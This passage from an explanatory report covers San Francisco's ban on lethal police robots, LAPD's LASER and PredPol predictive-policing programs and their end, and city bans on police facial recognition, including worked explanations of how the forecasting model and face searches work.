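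City ordinances in San Francisco need two votes, and the second was due on December 6. The story drew international news coverage in the week between the votes. On December 5, the three supervisors who had voted no joined dozens of protesters outside City Hall, where one sign read "We all saw that movie… No Killer Robots." The next day, five supervisors switched sides, and the board voted 8 to 3 to ban lethal force by robots. It then unanimously passed the full equipment policy, including the ban.

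Gordon Mar, one of those who switched, said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). Supervisor Dean Preston, who had opposed the policy from the start, complained that the public had not had enough time to comment. Supporters of the original text replied that nothing of substance had changed in a week. The text was indeed substantively the same, so the public reaction is the most likely reason for the switch. The American Friends Service Committee had lobbied against lethal robots for months before the first vote, but the policy passed anyway.

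### The ban four years later

The board sent the question of lethal robots back to committee in case it wanted to allow a limited version, but none has passed. SFPD's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* still states: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." Police may use robots for bombs, warrants and other dangerous situations, so the deployment counts as reshaped.

The annual review has been less reliable than the ban. Preston told the local news site 48 hills (2024) that the police did not produce the required report in 2023. In March 2024, voters passed a measure that let police try out new technology without the supervisors' approval, but it could not override AB 481. The reviews have since become routine. In 2025, officers used only the small throwable robots outside training, seven times in all, and the department recorded no resulting injuries or complaints. The supervisors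 approved the latest report 11 to 0 on June 30, 2026 (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy*, 2026).

San Francisco's ban has outlasted New York's cancellation partly because it is harder to undo. A New York mayor could bring back Digidog by announcing it. San Francisco's police could arm a robot only if the supervisors approved it in a public vote, and the supervisors would remember the opposition they faced last time.

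### Alarming looks or a public vote?

One explanation for these fights is that people oppose robots that look frightening. New York in 2021 fits this explanation well, because no vote was coming up and Digidog's appearance was a large part of the reaction. The two other robots in the NYPD's 2026 policy also carry cameras into dangerous places under remote control, but they are low boxes on tracks, and neither has become a public issue the way Digidog did.

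Digidog looked much the same in 2023, when its critics lost, so its appearance can explain why people paid attention but not why officials gave in the first time and not the second. Appearance also doesn't explain the dispute in San Francisco, where the robots had looked the same through years of service without a public fight.

The other explanation is that a scheduled public vote creates opposition because people learn what is planned and when they can object. San Francisco partly supports this. AB 481 was the reason there was a draft to read, and the second vote meant the decision was not yet final when people protested. Yet the law applies throughout California, and the American Friends Service Committee found that most elected officials approved what the police proposed unless advocates organized against it. In February 2026, San Francisco's police held two public meetings on their equipment,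 including robots, and received no feedback at either, according to SFPD's *AB 481 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

San Francisco's November 2022 proposal stood out because it would have let police use robots to kill people. That idea alarmed protesters, partly because of films, and the look of the actual machines had little to do with it. Their alarm brought them to City Hall, where officials still had to hold a second vote. In Oakland, police wanted to be able to arm a robot with live shotgun rounds, but public opposition made them drop the plan in October 2022, before it became policy.

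Opponents can still lose when a robot alarms people and its approval requires a public vote. Los Angeles' city council postponed a vote on a robot dog in March 2023 after protests, but later accepted the robot. According to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026), Seattle's council approved a federal grant in April 2026 that paid for a $360,000 Spot for the police bomb squad, and the police plan to get a second.

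San Francisco's current dispute is about drones, which AB 481 also covers. The police have 98 of them and flew them about 1,122 times between January and August 2025. Solinsky Duryea (2026) reported in *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest* that the city's Police Commission voted 5 to 1 in October 2026 to loosen the rules on their use. A month later, Bultman (2026) found vague and missing entries in the flight records, as described in *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns*. Small drones are familiar and these carry no weapons, so their appearance is unlikely to explain the opposition. The new rules still need the supervisors' approval, so opponents have another chance to defeat them.

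## Predictive policing in Los Angeles and Santa Cruz

For most of the 2010s, the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) used two systems for predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. Few residents could have known that software was helping to decide where police went. Operation LASER ranked people and marked out zones with a lot of gun crime. PredPol forecast which city blocks would have crime in the next 12 hours. A local campaign group, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, fought both, and the police dropped LASER in 2019 and PredPol in 2020. Santa Cruz, a small city on the California coast and one of the first to try predictive policing, banned it in 2020.

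### How LASER chose people

LASER stood for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration. Its designers compared it to laser surgery, with offenders as the tumors. It started in one police area in 2011, received about $900,000 in federal grants, and had spread to 16 of the city's 21 areas by 2018. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) gives the fullest public account of how it worked.

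Analysts in each area read the latest arrest reports, investigative reports and the cards that officers fill in after questioning someone on the street. If a name came up in connection with violence or a gun, an analyst looked into that person's record using Palantir software that searches many police databases at once. Under the 2017 rules, the analyst then gave the person five points for being in a gang, five for being on parole or probation, five for each arrest for a violent crime in the past two years, five for each incident involving a gun in that time, and one for each "quality police contact". A gang member on probation with two recent arrests for violent crimes and three such contacts would score 23.

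The 12 people with the most points in each area became its "chronic offenders". Officers received bulletins with each person's photo, address and car, and could send the person a warning letter, knock on their door or check that they were obeying their parole terms. The standard bulletin warned that being on the list did not give officers legal grounds for a stop.

This was a risk score, a number that ranks a person for attention or investigation, and it was simple enough to work out on paper. Arrests added points, but the written rules did not explain what to do when prosecutors had rejected the case. Department guidance also told officers they could stop and interview people on the list, and each interview could add another point. Police staff told the inspector general that only contacts involving a gun were supposed to count, which would have limited this effect, but nobody had written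 that rule down.

LASER also targeted places. Analysts drew boxes on a map around clusters of gun crime and kept each box for at least nine months. Officers spent spare patrol time in those areas to be visible.

### How PredPol chose places

The LAPD first tried PredPol in the Foothill area in 2011 and later used it across the city for car theft and theft from cars. The software used no information about individuals. It divided the map into squares about 500 feet on a side and marked the ones with the highest crime forecasts for each 12-hour shift. Officers drove to the marked squares when they had no calls to answer.

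The forecasts used a self-exciting model, in which each event temporarily raises the expected rate of further events. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. The reasoning for crime is that a thief who has done well on a block may come back, or others may have the same idea. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, published the formula for a single square:

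expected crimes per day = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since that crime)

Here μ is the square's background rate, which the software estimates from past crimes there. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers, ω determines how quickly that effect fades, and e is about 2.718.

As an invented example, suppose a square has a background rate of 0.01 car thefts per day, or one every hundred days, and that θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. Right after a theft, the expected rate rises by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, to 0.03, three times the background rate. The extra 0.02 shrinks to about 0.007 after ten days and is almost gone after a month. A second square with a background rate of 0.025 and no recent thefts ranks below the first on the day of the theft, but above it after three days.

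The software mostly sent officers back to the same blocks, so the background crime rate seems to have mattered more than the aftershocks of recent crimes. In the one Los Angeles division where Mohler and colleagues measured this, 97 percent of the squares the algorithm picked on one day were on the next day's map too, and 62 percent were still there after a month. For a human analyst's picks, the figures were 27 percent and 3 percent.

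### Did the forecasts work?

The main evidence in PredPol's favor is the field trial that Mohler and colleagues ran in three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the algorithm and a police analyst separately chose 20 squares per shift, and a random draw decided which map the officers got. The maps looked alike, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. The squares covered only around 1 percent of the land or less. Over 510 days, the algorithm's squares contained 4.2 percent of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars on days when officers used its map, against 2.2 percent for the analysts' squares on days when officers used theirs.

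The evidence that it reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues estimated that patrols using the algorithm's maps cut crime by an average of 7.4 percent, which the Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts* translates into 4.3 fewer crimes a week. The estimate for the analysts' maps was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. But both estimates depend on how crime varied with the time officers spent in the squares. Only the maps were assigned at random, and officers have more time to patrol on quiet days. The raw totals show little difference. Foothill had 346 crimes on the 62 days assigned to the algorithm and 347 on the 62 assigned to the analyst. These counts are too small to rule out a 7 percent effect, but they don't support one either.

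Nearly everyone involved also had an interest in the result. Five of the paper's seven authors held stock in PredPol, including two who had co-founded it. The other two worked for the LAPD and for Kent Police in England, which hosted a separate accuracy test. The paper disclosed all this, and the random draw makes the accuracy result hard to bias, but the crime reduction still needed an independent check. The inspector general's office attempted one in 2019 but abandoned a detailed analysis because the department's two tracking systems disagreed about how long officers had spent in the squares. For one area, the systems showed 3,877 hours and 901 hours for the same year.

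In 2023 the news outlet The Markup checked 23,631 predictions PredPol made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, under half a percent, matched a later crime report. Plainfield police said they had hardly used the forecasts, so patrols are unlikely to have prevented the other predicted crimes.

The Markup's far worse figure isn't directly comparable to the 4.2 percent from the Los Angeles trial. The trial figure is the share of crimes that fell inside a predicted square, while The Markup's is the share of predictions that came true. On the algorithm's days in Los Angeles, officers got roughly 9,000 squares and 81 crimes fell inside them, so about 99 in 100 of those predictions were wrong too. Car theft on a given block in a given 12 hours is so rare that PredPol could forecast it better than an analyst and still almost always send officers to places where no crime was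 going to happen.

### The feedback loop

Seismographs pick up earthquakes wherever they happen, but police records contain only the crimes that somebody reported or an officer found. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) still uses PredPol to teach this difference. If police look harder in one neighborhood, they record more crime there, and the software uses those records to send even more police.

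In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested this on drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated drug use independently of police records by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. By that estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but police recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for 2011. It would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

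In a further simulation, officers found 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the extra crimes went back into its data. The algorithm's predictions then pointed more and more strongly to the places it had already chosen. The simulation involved no real patrols, and the 20 percent was a guess.

PredPol replied in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it did not forecast drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Others objected that PredPol learned from crime reports, not arrests. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that her Oakland data were crime reports too, and that the article had simplified the wording. That answers the second objection, but PredPol's own reply is a good one, because people usually report stolen cars to the police, while drug buyers don't report their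 purchases.

The mathematics partly supports both sides. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one officer who visits one of two neighborhoods each day. The more crime the records show for a neighborhood, the more likely the officer is to go there. Suppose a visit turns up a crime 10 percent of the time in one neighborhood and 11 percent in the other. If only the officer's discoveries enter the records, the officer will eventually go to the second neighborhood every time, although it has barely more crime. Including residents' reports weakens this effect, because they come in wherever the officer is, but does not eliminate it.

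Ensign and colleagues also proposed a fix. If police spend 90 percent of their time in one neighborhood and 10 percent in another, the software should discard 90 percent of the crimes officers discover in the first and 10 percent of those they discover in the second. In simulations, this brought the forecasts back to roughly the true rates. The fix assumes that crime reports and discoveries track real crime, which Ensign and colleagues admitted is doubtful.

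The feedback loop was probably weak for PredPol as Los Angeles used it. Most of its data came from victims, and patrols can also reduce recorded crime by deterring thieves. In one division of the field trial, 4.7 percent of crimes fell in the algorithm's squares when officers did not have its map, and 3.9 percent did when they had it. LASER was more vulnerable to the loop because its points came partly from arrests and street interviews, which record what officers chose to do.

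PredPol's founders also studied arrests during the trial. They found that people of color made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or an analyst had picked the squares (The Markup, 2021). This is evidence that the software did not make policing less fair, but it doesn't show that policing was fair before, which the campaign disputed.

### The campaign against LASER

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's 2018 report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, rejected "transparency" and "oversight" as goals and called for an end to predictive policing and to the police as an institution. Transparency still helped its campaign. The coalition sued the LAPD for records and published previously unseen documents about LASER, according to Resist's *How the LAPD Uses Data to Predict Crime*. The documents let reporters quote the department's own language. The Intercept (2018) highlighted the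 LAPD's comparison of the program to surgery and its use of the word "dosage" for the amount of visible policing in an area.

The coalition also asked the inspector general for a review, MuckRock reported in *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The inspector general works for the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the LAPD. In July 2018 the board held a special meeting on data-driven policing, where the coalition and the ACLU spoke. Opponents crowded a hearing in August, according to Courthouse News, and the board ordered the review. The police suspended the chronic offender list that month, seven months before the findings came out.

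The review, published on March 12, 2019, found that the program often did not follow its own rules. The database held 637 people. Of the 255 with detailed scores, 44 percent had at most one arrest for a violent crime on record, and about half of those listed had no gun arrests. Staff from the inspector general's office visited eight police areas. Two did not use the points, five took informal suggestions from officers, and three had listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes.

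The list's racial makeup is disputed. The review found that 31 percent of people on the active list were Black and 53 percent were Latino, close to their shares of arrests for violent crime. LPE Project's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* puts the Black share at nearly half, in a city where less than a tenth of residents are Black, and adds that a fifth of those listed had no prior arrests or police contact. The two sets of figures may come from different lists, since the inspector general's office checked race only for active names. The office also found 112 people with zero points, but thought this was probably because some areas had never scored them, so a zero did not prove a clean record.

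The review found less harm than the campaign's language suggested. Nearly 30 percent of the people in the database had no follow-up recorded, and when officers went to check on someone, they failed to find the person about 70 percent of the time. The office connected one complaint and one use of force to the list. But the records were so poor that it could not tell whether about half of the entries were related to LASER, so some harm may have gone unrecorded.

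The location data also had problems. Up to a third of the police time credited to LASER zones in 2018 came from cars in zones that included a police station. Violent crime fell 5 percent inside the zones and 4 percent outside them. Police made 24,247 visits to PredPol's squares in January 2019, but about three-quarters lasted less than a minute, so officers were probably driving past most of the time. The most visited square contained a police building.

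The police commission discussed the review in April 2019, at a meeting that protesters repeatedly interrupted. Chief Michel Moore announced the end of the chronic offender program, citing among other things "the face of its criticism", according to ABC7's *LAPD drops program that sought to predict crime amid bias accusations*. He planned to keep the hotspot patrols but rework them. The campaign deserves much of the credit for LASER's end because it asked for the review, and the police suspended the list soon after the first public hearing, before anyone had audited it.

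### Why PredPol ended

The LAPD used PredPol for another year. On April 15, 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a department memo ended its use immediately. The memo cited financial constraints, not the activists' concerns, BuzzFeed News reported. The mayor had frozen new contracts and told departments to cut spending. Moore called it "a hard decision" and cited projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). Campaigners did not believe him and credited their own protests. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition argued that predictive policing had been "roundly discredited".

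The budget reason looks odd because the inspector general had noted in a March 2019 review that the company was providing PredPol to the department for free. Both could be true, since Moore was talking about future costs and the free arrangement may have been running out. If so, the department would have needed a new paid contract just when the mayor had frozen such contracts.

The pandemic therefore explains the timing well, but not why Moore judged this software expendable. After eight years the department could not show that PredPol reduced crime, and keeping it would have meant defending a new contract to the people who had just defeated LASER. The campaign probably made PredPol easier to cut, but there is no direct evidence that the department would have dropped it without the budget crisis.

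### Santa Cruz bans a practice it had already dropped

PredPol was based in Santa Cruz, and the city's police began a predictive policing pilot in 2011. Andy Mills ended predictive policing there when he became police chief in 2017. On June 23, 2020, the city council voted 7 to 0 to ban predictive policing and facial recognition, with final adoption due in August. It was the first ban on predictive policing by a US city, according to *Santa Cruz becomes first U.S. city to approve ban on predictive policing* (Ibarra, 2020).

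Mayor Justin Cummings proposed the ban after taking part in a panel on surveillance, according to Oakland Privacy's *First Municipal Ban on Predictive Policing in Santa Cruz*. Cummings, the city's first Black mayor, considered the software unnecessary and liable to support racist policing, as Asher-Schapiro (2020) reported in *In a U.S. first, Santa Cruz set to ban predictive policing technology*. Civil rights and racial justice groups backed him. The council voted during that summer's Black Lives Matter protests, where Mills had knelt with demonstrators. KQED reported that Mills supported the ban and told the council that predictive policing had put officers in conflict with communities.

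The ban passed easily because the mayor, the police chief and every council member supported it, and there was no system still in use. It mattered because without it, a later chief could have reversed Mills's decision as easily as New York's mayor brought back Digidog. The ban was part of a wider surveillance oversight ordinance. New Orleans and Oakland soon passed their own bans, according to EFF.

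### What came afterwards

Los Angeles never passed a ban, and its police kept using data. In 2019 the department was planning "precision policing", which would combine detailed crime analysis with more neighborhood involvement. A later program is called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition argues that it depends on the same mass of surveillance equipment as LASER did. LASER and PredPol both count as stopped, but the coalition wanted abolition, and by that standard it ended two programs while the practice continued under another name.

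PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, but American police still use forecasts. In July 2026, the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* called predictive policing one of the most debated and misunderstood police strategies.

The dispute is more active in Britain. In *Automated Racism* (2025), Amnesty International UK found that almost three-quarters of the country's police forces had used some form of predictive policing, and called for a ban. Two months later the campaign group Statewatch published documents, obtained through freedom of information requests, about a Ministry of Justice project to predict who might commit murder. The ministry said the project was only research. The EU's AI Act restricts some predictions about individuals, but it does not bind British police.

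The British government and police are meanwhile expanding their use of AI. A national hub called PoliceAI, announced in June 2026, is meant to speed up investigations and could free up 3,000 officers, according to International Business Times UK's *PoliceAI* (2026). Much of this work does not involve predicting crime. SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI* lists British police pilots that transcribe recordings and write reports, as well as pilots that forecast crime hotspots. But Bedfordshire's police force presents its AI, virtual reality headsets and facial recognition vans as ways to stop crime before it happens, according to Hutchinson's *Fighting crime with code* (2026).

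LASER ran on software from Palantir, which is also part of the British dispute. The company is developing tools that would let investigators analyze data from mobile phones, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026). London's Metropolitan Police has tested another Palantir product, and had to assess the risks to people's data. *Met Palantir pilot* (Adshead, 2026) found gaps in that assessment on surveillance, transparency and consultation with staff. An investigative tool doesn't forecast crime, but LASER's analysts also began with software that combined scattered police records, and assigned points afterwards.

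## City bans on police facial recognition

In 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban facial recognition, and by 2024 about 20 other cities and counties had done the same. One was Santa Cruz, whose 2020 ordinance also banned predictive policing. Officers in some of these places kept getting other police forces to run face searches for them, and New Orleans repealed part of its ban. Detroit kept the technology but put it under strict rules after three wrongful arrests.

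### How a face search works

When a shop's camera films a thief, an officer can upload a still from the video, called the probe image, to facial recognition software. The software finds the face, straightens it, and uses a neural network to turn it into a list of numbers, often several hundred. Developers train the network on a huge set of photos so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists.

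The software has already made such a list for every photo in a gallery, such as a state's mug shots or driver's license photos. It compares the probe's list with each of these and gives each gallery photo a similarity score. One common method scales every list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, multiplies the two lists together number by number, and adds up the results, so identical lists score 1. If each list had only two numbers, a probe with the list (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 against a gallery photo with the list (0.8, 0.6), but 0.6 against one with the list (1, 0).

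The officer sees the gallery photos with the highest scores. Some systems show only photos above a set score, while others always show a fixed number, even if every match is weak. MacMillan (2024) reported in The Washington Post that an officer may have to choose one face from dozens of candidates. Police usually call the result a lead rather than proof.

Facial recognition software with a low error rate can still produce many false matches because each search makes so many comparisons. If the gallery holds a million people and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons, a single search will produce about ten false matches. If the suspect is in the gallery, the officer sees perhaps 11 faces, one of which is right. If the suspect isn't in the gallery, all ten are wrong, and the officer can't tell that from the list. With software a hundred times better, 1,000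 searches for people who aren't in the gallery would still produce about 100 false matches. A false match also tends to look a lot like the suspect, so a human check may not catch it.

Live facial recognition compares every face that passes a camera with a watchlist. If 50,000 people walk past in a day and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, officers get five false alerts. If only two wanted people walk past that day, most of the alerts are wrong.

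### San Francisco's ban

In *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, Mehrotra (2019) traced the ban to the false arrest of Denise Green, a case that did not involve facial recognition. Officers held Green, an off-duty city transit driver, at gunpoint in 2009 after a license plate reader misread her plate, according to Mission Local (2024).

In January 2019, San Francisco Supervisor Aaron Peskin proposed a surveillance oversight ordinance that would also ban facial recognition. Its supporters included civil rights, racial justice, LGBTQ, immigrants' rights and homeless advocacy groups, according to ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*. The police union did not attend a committee hearing on the proposal but emailed its supporters a form letter to send to the supervisors. Peskin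 received many copies, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police rally opposition to proposed law*.

San Francisco's supervisors passed the ordinance 8 to 1 in May 2019. According to Biometric Update, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told Reuters that the ban would leave the city "frozen in time with outdated technology". He argued that facial recognition would help police find suspects and missing people faster and more cheaply.

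That June, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors set out the ban in detail in a follow-up law, *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019). It barred city departments from acting to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition or any information that came from it. The supervisors found that the technology's danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits". As under the ACLU's model text, anyone could sue over a violation, but they first had to give the city 30 days to fix it.

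The ban did not cover private businesses or federally regulated parts of the airport and port. The district attorney and the sheriff could exempt an investigative tool by certifying in writing that they needed it. A department that accidentally received a face match it hadn't requested did not violate the ban, as long as it reported the match afterwards.

In December 2019 the supervisors added another exception because some ordinary devices, such as phones that unlock with the owner's face, have facial recognition built in. Departments could keep these devices if staff did not use the feature.

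The ban probably passed so easily because San Francisco's police had tested face searches but did not rely on them. No detective could cite a recent case that the ban would have left unsolved. Denver's Flock opponents, by contrast, had to argue against cameras that officials already credited with hundreds of arrests. Crump, who had studied how Seattle acquired its police drone, told the ABA Journal that this was the first time she had seen communities halt a surveillance technology. Usually they debated it and then adopted it with promises of oversight.

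### How the bans spread

Somerville, Massachusetts, and the California cities of Oakland and Berkeley passed bans later in 2019. EFF counted at least 16 more municipalities that followed San Francisco within three years. MacMillan cites an industry association's count of 21 cities and counties, plus the state of Vermont, by 2024.

Many of the 2020 bans came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. In June 2020, The New York Times reported the first known false arrest based on a face match, in Detroit. Austin, Texas, banned facial recognition the same month, in a resolution that also restricted tear gas and chokeholds. An Austin campaigner told MacMillan that the community had discussed such reforms for years before the outcry made them possible.

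Portland, Oregon, went further than San Francisco by also banning facial recognition in private businesses open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city over the measure, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021).

### Searches through other agencies

Police in a city with a ban can ask a neighboring force to run a facial recognition search. The Markup examined 17 bans and found that officials in six of the cities had acknowledged loopholes that let police get face matches from outside sources. Some loopholes were deliberate. Pittsburgh's ordinance, for example, exempts software that other government bodies operate. Council member Ricky Burgess, who called the bill "window dressing", pointed out this exemption before voting for it.

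San Francisco's ordinance was stricter, but MacMillan found that officers had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since 2019, none of which returned a match. A police spokesman admitted that the requests violated the ordinance, but the city did not penalize the department. In Austin, officers received results from at least 13 searches, and one officer replied to a set of photos, "That's him! Thank you very much." Most of the results came through an officer in the suburb of Leander who had access to Clearview AI, a search service with billions of photos copied from websites.

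These numbers are small for cities of that size, so the bans probably prevented most searches. But the numbers include only searches that left a record and later became public. EFF asked San Francisco's police for documents about facial recognition and about a regional intelligence center that runs face searches. The city's public records appeals body ruled that the police had failed to respond adequately. Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney, told MacMillan that officers also sent suspects' photos to other forces, which might run face searches on them without a formal request. The police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

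In 2024 Secure Justice, a group that monitors police surveillance, sued San Francisco over the outside searches and 42 alleged failures to give notice required by the ordinance, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025). The case was still running in July 2026. In October 2025 Supervisor Matt Dorsey introduced a bill to limit the right to bring such suits, saying that right encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits".

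A ban on city use also does not cover private searches. In Reno, Nevada, police arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's facial recognition system matched his face. The Innocence Project and the ACLU have since joined his lawsuit, according to Burt's *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (2026).

### San Francisco's voters loosen the rules

Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed put on the ballot and voters passed in March 2024, further weakened San Francisco's ban. It lets police try new technology without the Board of Supervisors' approval. Police have a year to send the board a policy for a new tool, and can then keep using it unless the board votes no. The measure also exempts police cameras and drones from the surveillance ordinance.

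In *Police Department Policies and Procedures*, the official summary for voters, the Ballot Simplification Committee warned that those cameras and drones could include facial recognition. But an EFF policy analyst told Mission Local that the group's lawyers believed the 2019 ban would still apply. The San Francisco Administrative Code supports both readings. The ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of its chapter, which suggests that it overrides other provisions. However, the wording of Proposition E exempts police cameras and drones from the entire chapter, including the ban. A court may have to decide whether the ban still covers them.

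Police have used the one-year rule for a different tool. In October 2024 they began testing devices that fire a GPS tag at a fleeing car, and the supervisors approved the policy for them in April 2026, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 50-26* (2026). By then, voting no would have meant taking away something officers already used. From January 2027 a simple majority of supervisors can amend Proposition E, but the current board is reducing oversight. In July 2026 it voted 7 to 4 to audit the city's surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. The change was part of a 362-page bill that city lawyers prepared using AI to search for redundant rules. One supervisor used Anthropic's Claude to work out what the bill changed, Mission Local (2026) reported.

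48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026) goes too far in concluding that the ban no longer has any effect. City departments still may not run face searches, and there is no public evidence that police cameras or drones in San Francisco use facial recognition, although the audit was one of the main ways anyone would find out if they did.

### Live alerts in New Orleans

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020. After Mayor LaToya Cantrell asked for a reversal, the city council partly repealed the ban in July 2022 and let police request face searches for suspects in violent crimes. The police also had to report their use of the technology to the council.

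The police went well beyond this. Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police detective, has a private network of more than 5,000 cameras, and more than 200 of them could recognize faces. From early 2023, it sent an alert to officers' phones whenever one of those cameras detected someone on a watchlist. At least 34 arrests followed, and police reported none of them to the council, according to Biometric Update. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the ordinance did not allow an outside group to run live facial recognition. Bryan Lagarde, Project NOLA's founder, said he had been open about it from the start.

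Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick stopped the alerts in April 2025 after concluding that they probably broke the law. The Washington Post revealed the system the next month. Kirkpatrick then asked the council to legalize live alerts. She cited the escape of ten jail inmates that May, one of whom Project NOLA's cameras had tracked. "Everybody has been able to see the benefit," she said, according to Biometric Update. But she also supported a city-run system with limits and without Project NOLA, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*.

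Civil liberties groups opposed a proposal to expand police facial recognition in New Orleans. Council member Oliver Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew it in August 2025, and his campaign said it needed "further study on impacts", according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The campaign also cited legal questions about a new state law on immigration enforcement, so it is unclear how much the opposition influenced the withdrawal. The city's 2022 rules still allow ordinary face searches, but live alerts to police are paused.

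### Milwaukee's police back down

In Milwaukee, residents opposed facial recognition before the police had a system of their own. In spring 2025, the company Biometrica offered the police its software in exchange for 2.5 million mug shots, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*. The trade would have let the police get the software without an ordinary purchase and given a private company photos of many people who had not been convicted.

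At an April 2025 meeting of the Fire and Police Commission, which oversees the police, all 29 residents who spoke about police facial recognition opposed it, according to the ACLU of Wisconsin's *Facial Recognition*. At the meeting, the police admitted that they had used neighboring agencies' systems for years without a local policy. They continued drafting a policy for another ten months.

*Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (Holmes, 2026) reported that more than 60 residents came to the next big hearing, on February 5, 2026. Every public speaker was again opposed, though residents who attend such hearings aren't a random sample of the city. The next day the police announced a moratorium on all use of the technology, including other agencies' systems. The commission had been considering its own order, and *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of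 Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) reported that the commission and the city council were ready to act if the police did not.

The police cited public concern "particularly in light of national circumstances". Milwaukee County's sheriff, Denita Ball, also decided against the technology. She said local advocates had raised "valid concerns" about who might get access to the data "in the current national climate", according to FOX6's *Milwaukee County Sheriff's Office won't use facial recognition tech*. They were probably thinking of federal immigration enforcement.

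Milwaukee's system counts as paused because the police adopted a voluntary moratorium on facial recognition, although news reports called it a ban. The police chief can end the moratorium without a vote. In New York, a coalition of 27 groups is still campaigning for city and state bans.

### Detroit keeps the technology under new rules

Campaigners in Detroit sought a ban in 2019 and 2020 but did not get one. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, over watches stolen from a Detroit shop in 2018, and held him for 30 hours. Software had matched a blurry still from the shop's video with his driver's license photo. Police then showed a set of photos to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft itself, and she picked him. Williams had been driving home from work at the time of the theft.

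Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and agreed to rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. Police may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, and a photo lineup after the match is not enough without independent evidence linking the person to the crime. Officers must be trained on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of color, and the department had to audit every case since 2017 in which it used a face match to get an arrest warrant.

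The rule on lineups matters because a lineup is a poor check on a face search. The software searches a huge gallery for the person who looks most like the suspect, so a witness is likely to pick the same person. In Florida, police arrested a man named Dillon in August 2024 over an attempt to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Their evidence was a match from grainy photos and a restaurant employee's identification of him in a lineup, according to the ACLU's account in Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

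Detroit's facial recognition searches have fallen by 91 percent since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). The city has had three known wrongful arrests from face matches in total. Its system was clearly reshaped, although lawsuits by people it had harmed changed it more than public meetings did.

A federal judge in Kentucky has since applied part of the same principle. In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith let a man sue the detective who had arrested him for check fraud. Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after the man showed that he wasn't at the bank.

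### Accuracy and wrongful arrests

The best-known early evidence of bias is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three companies' programs on photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The programs misclassified the sex of up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Campaigners often cited the study in support of bans. However, the programs guessed people's sex rather than their identity, and the companies have since replaced the versions tested.

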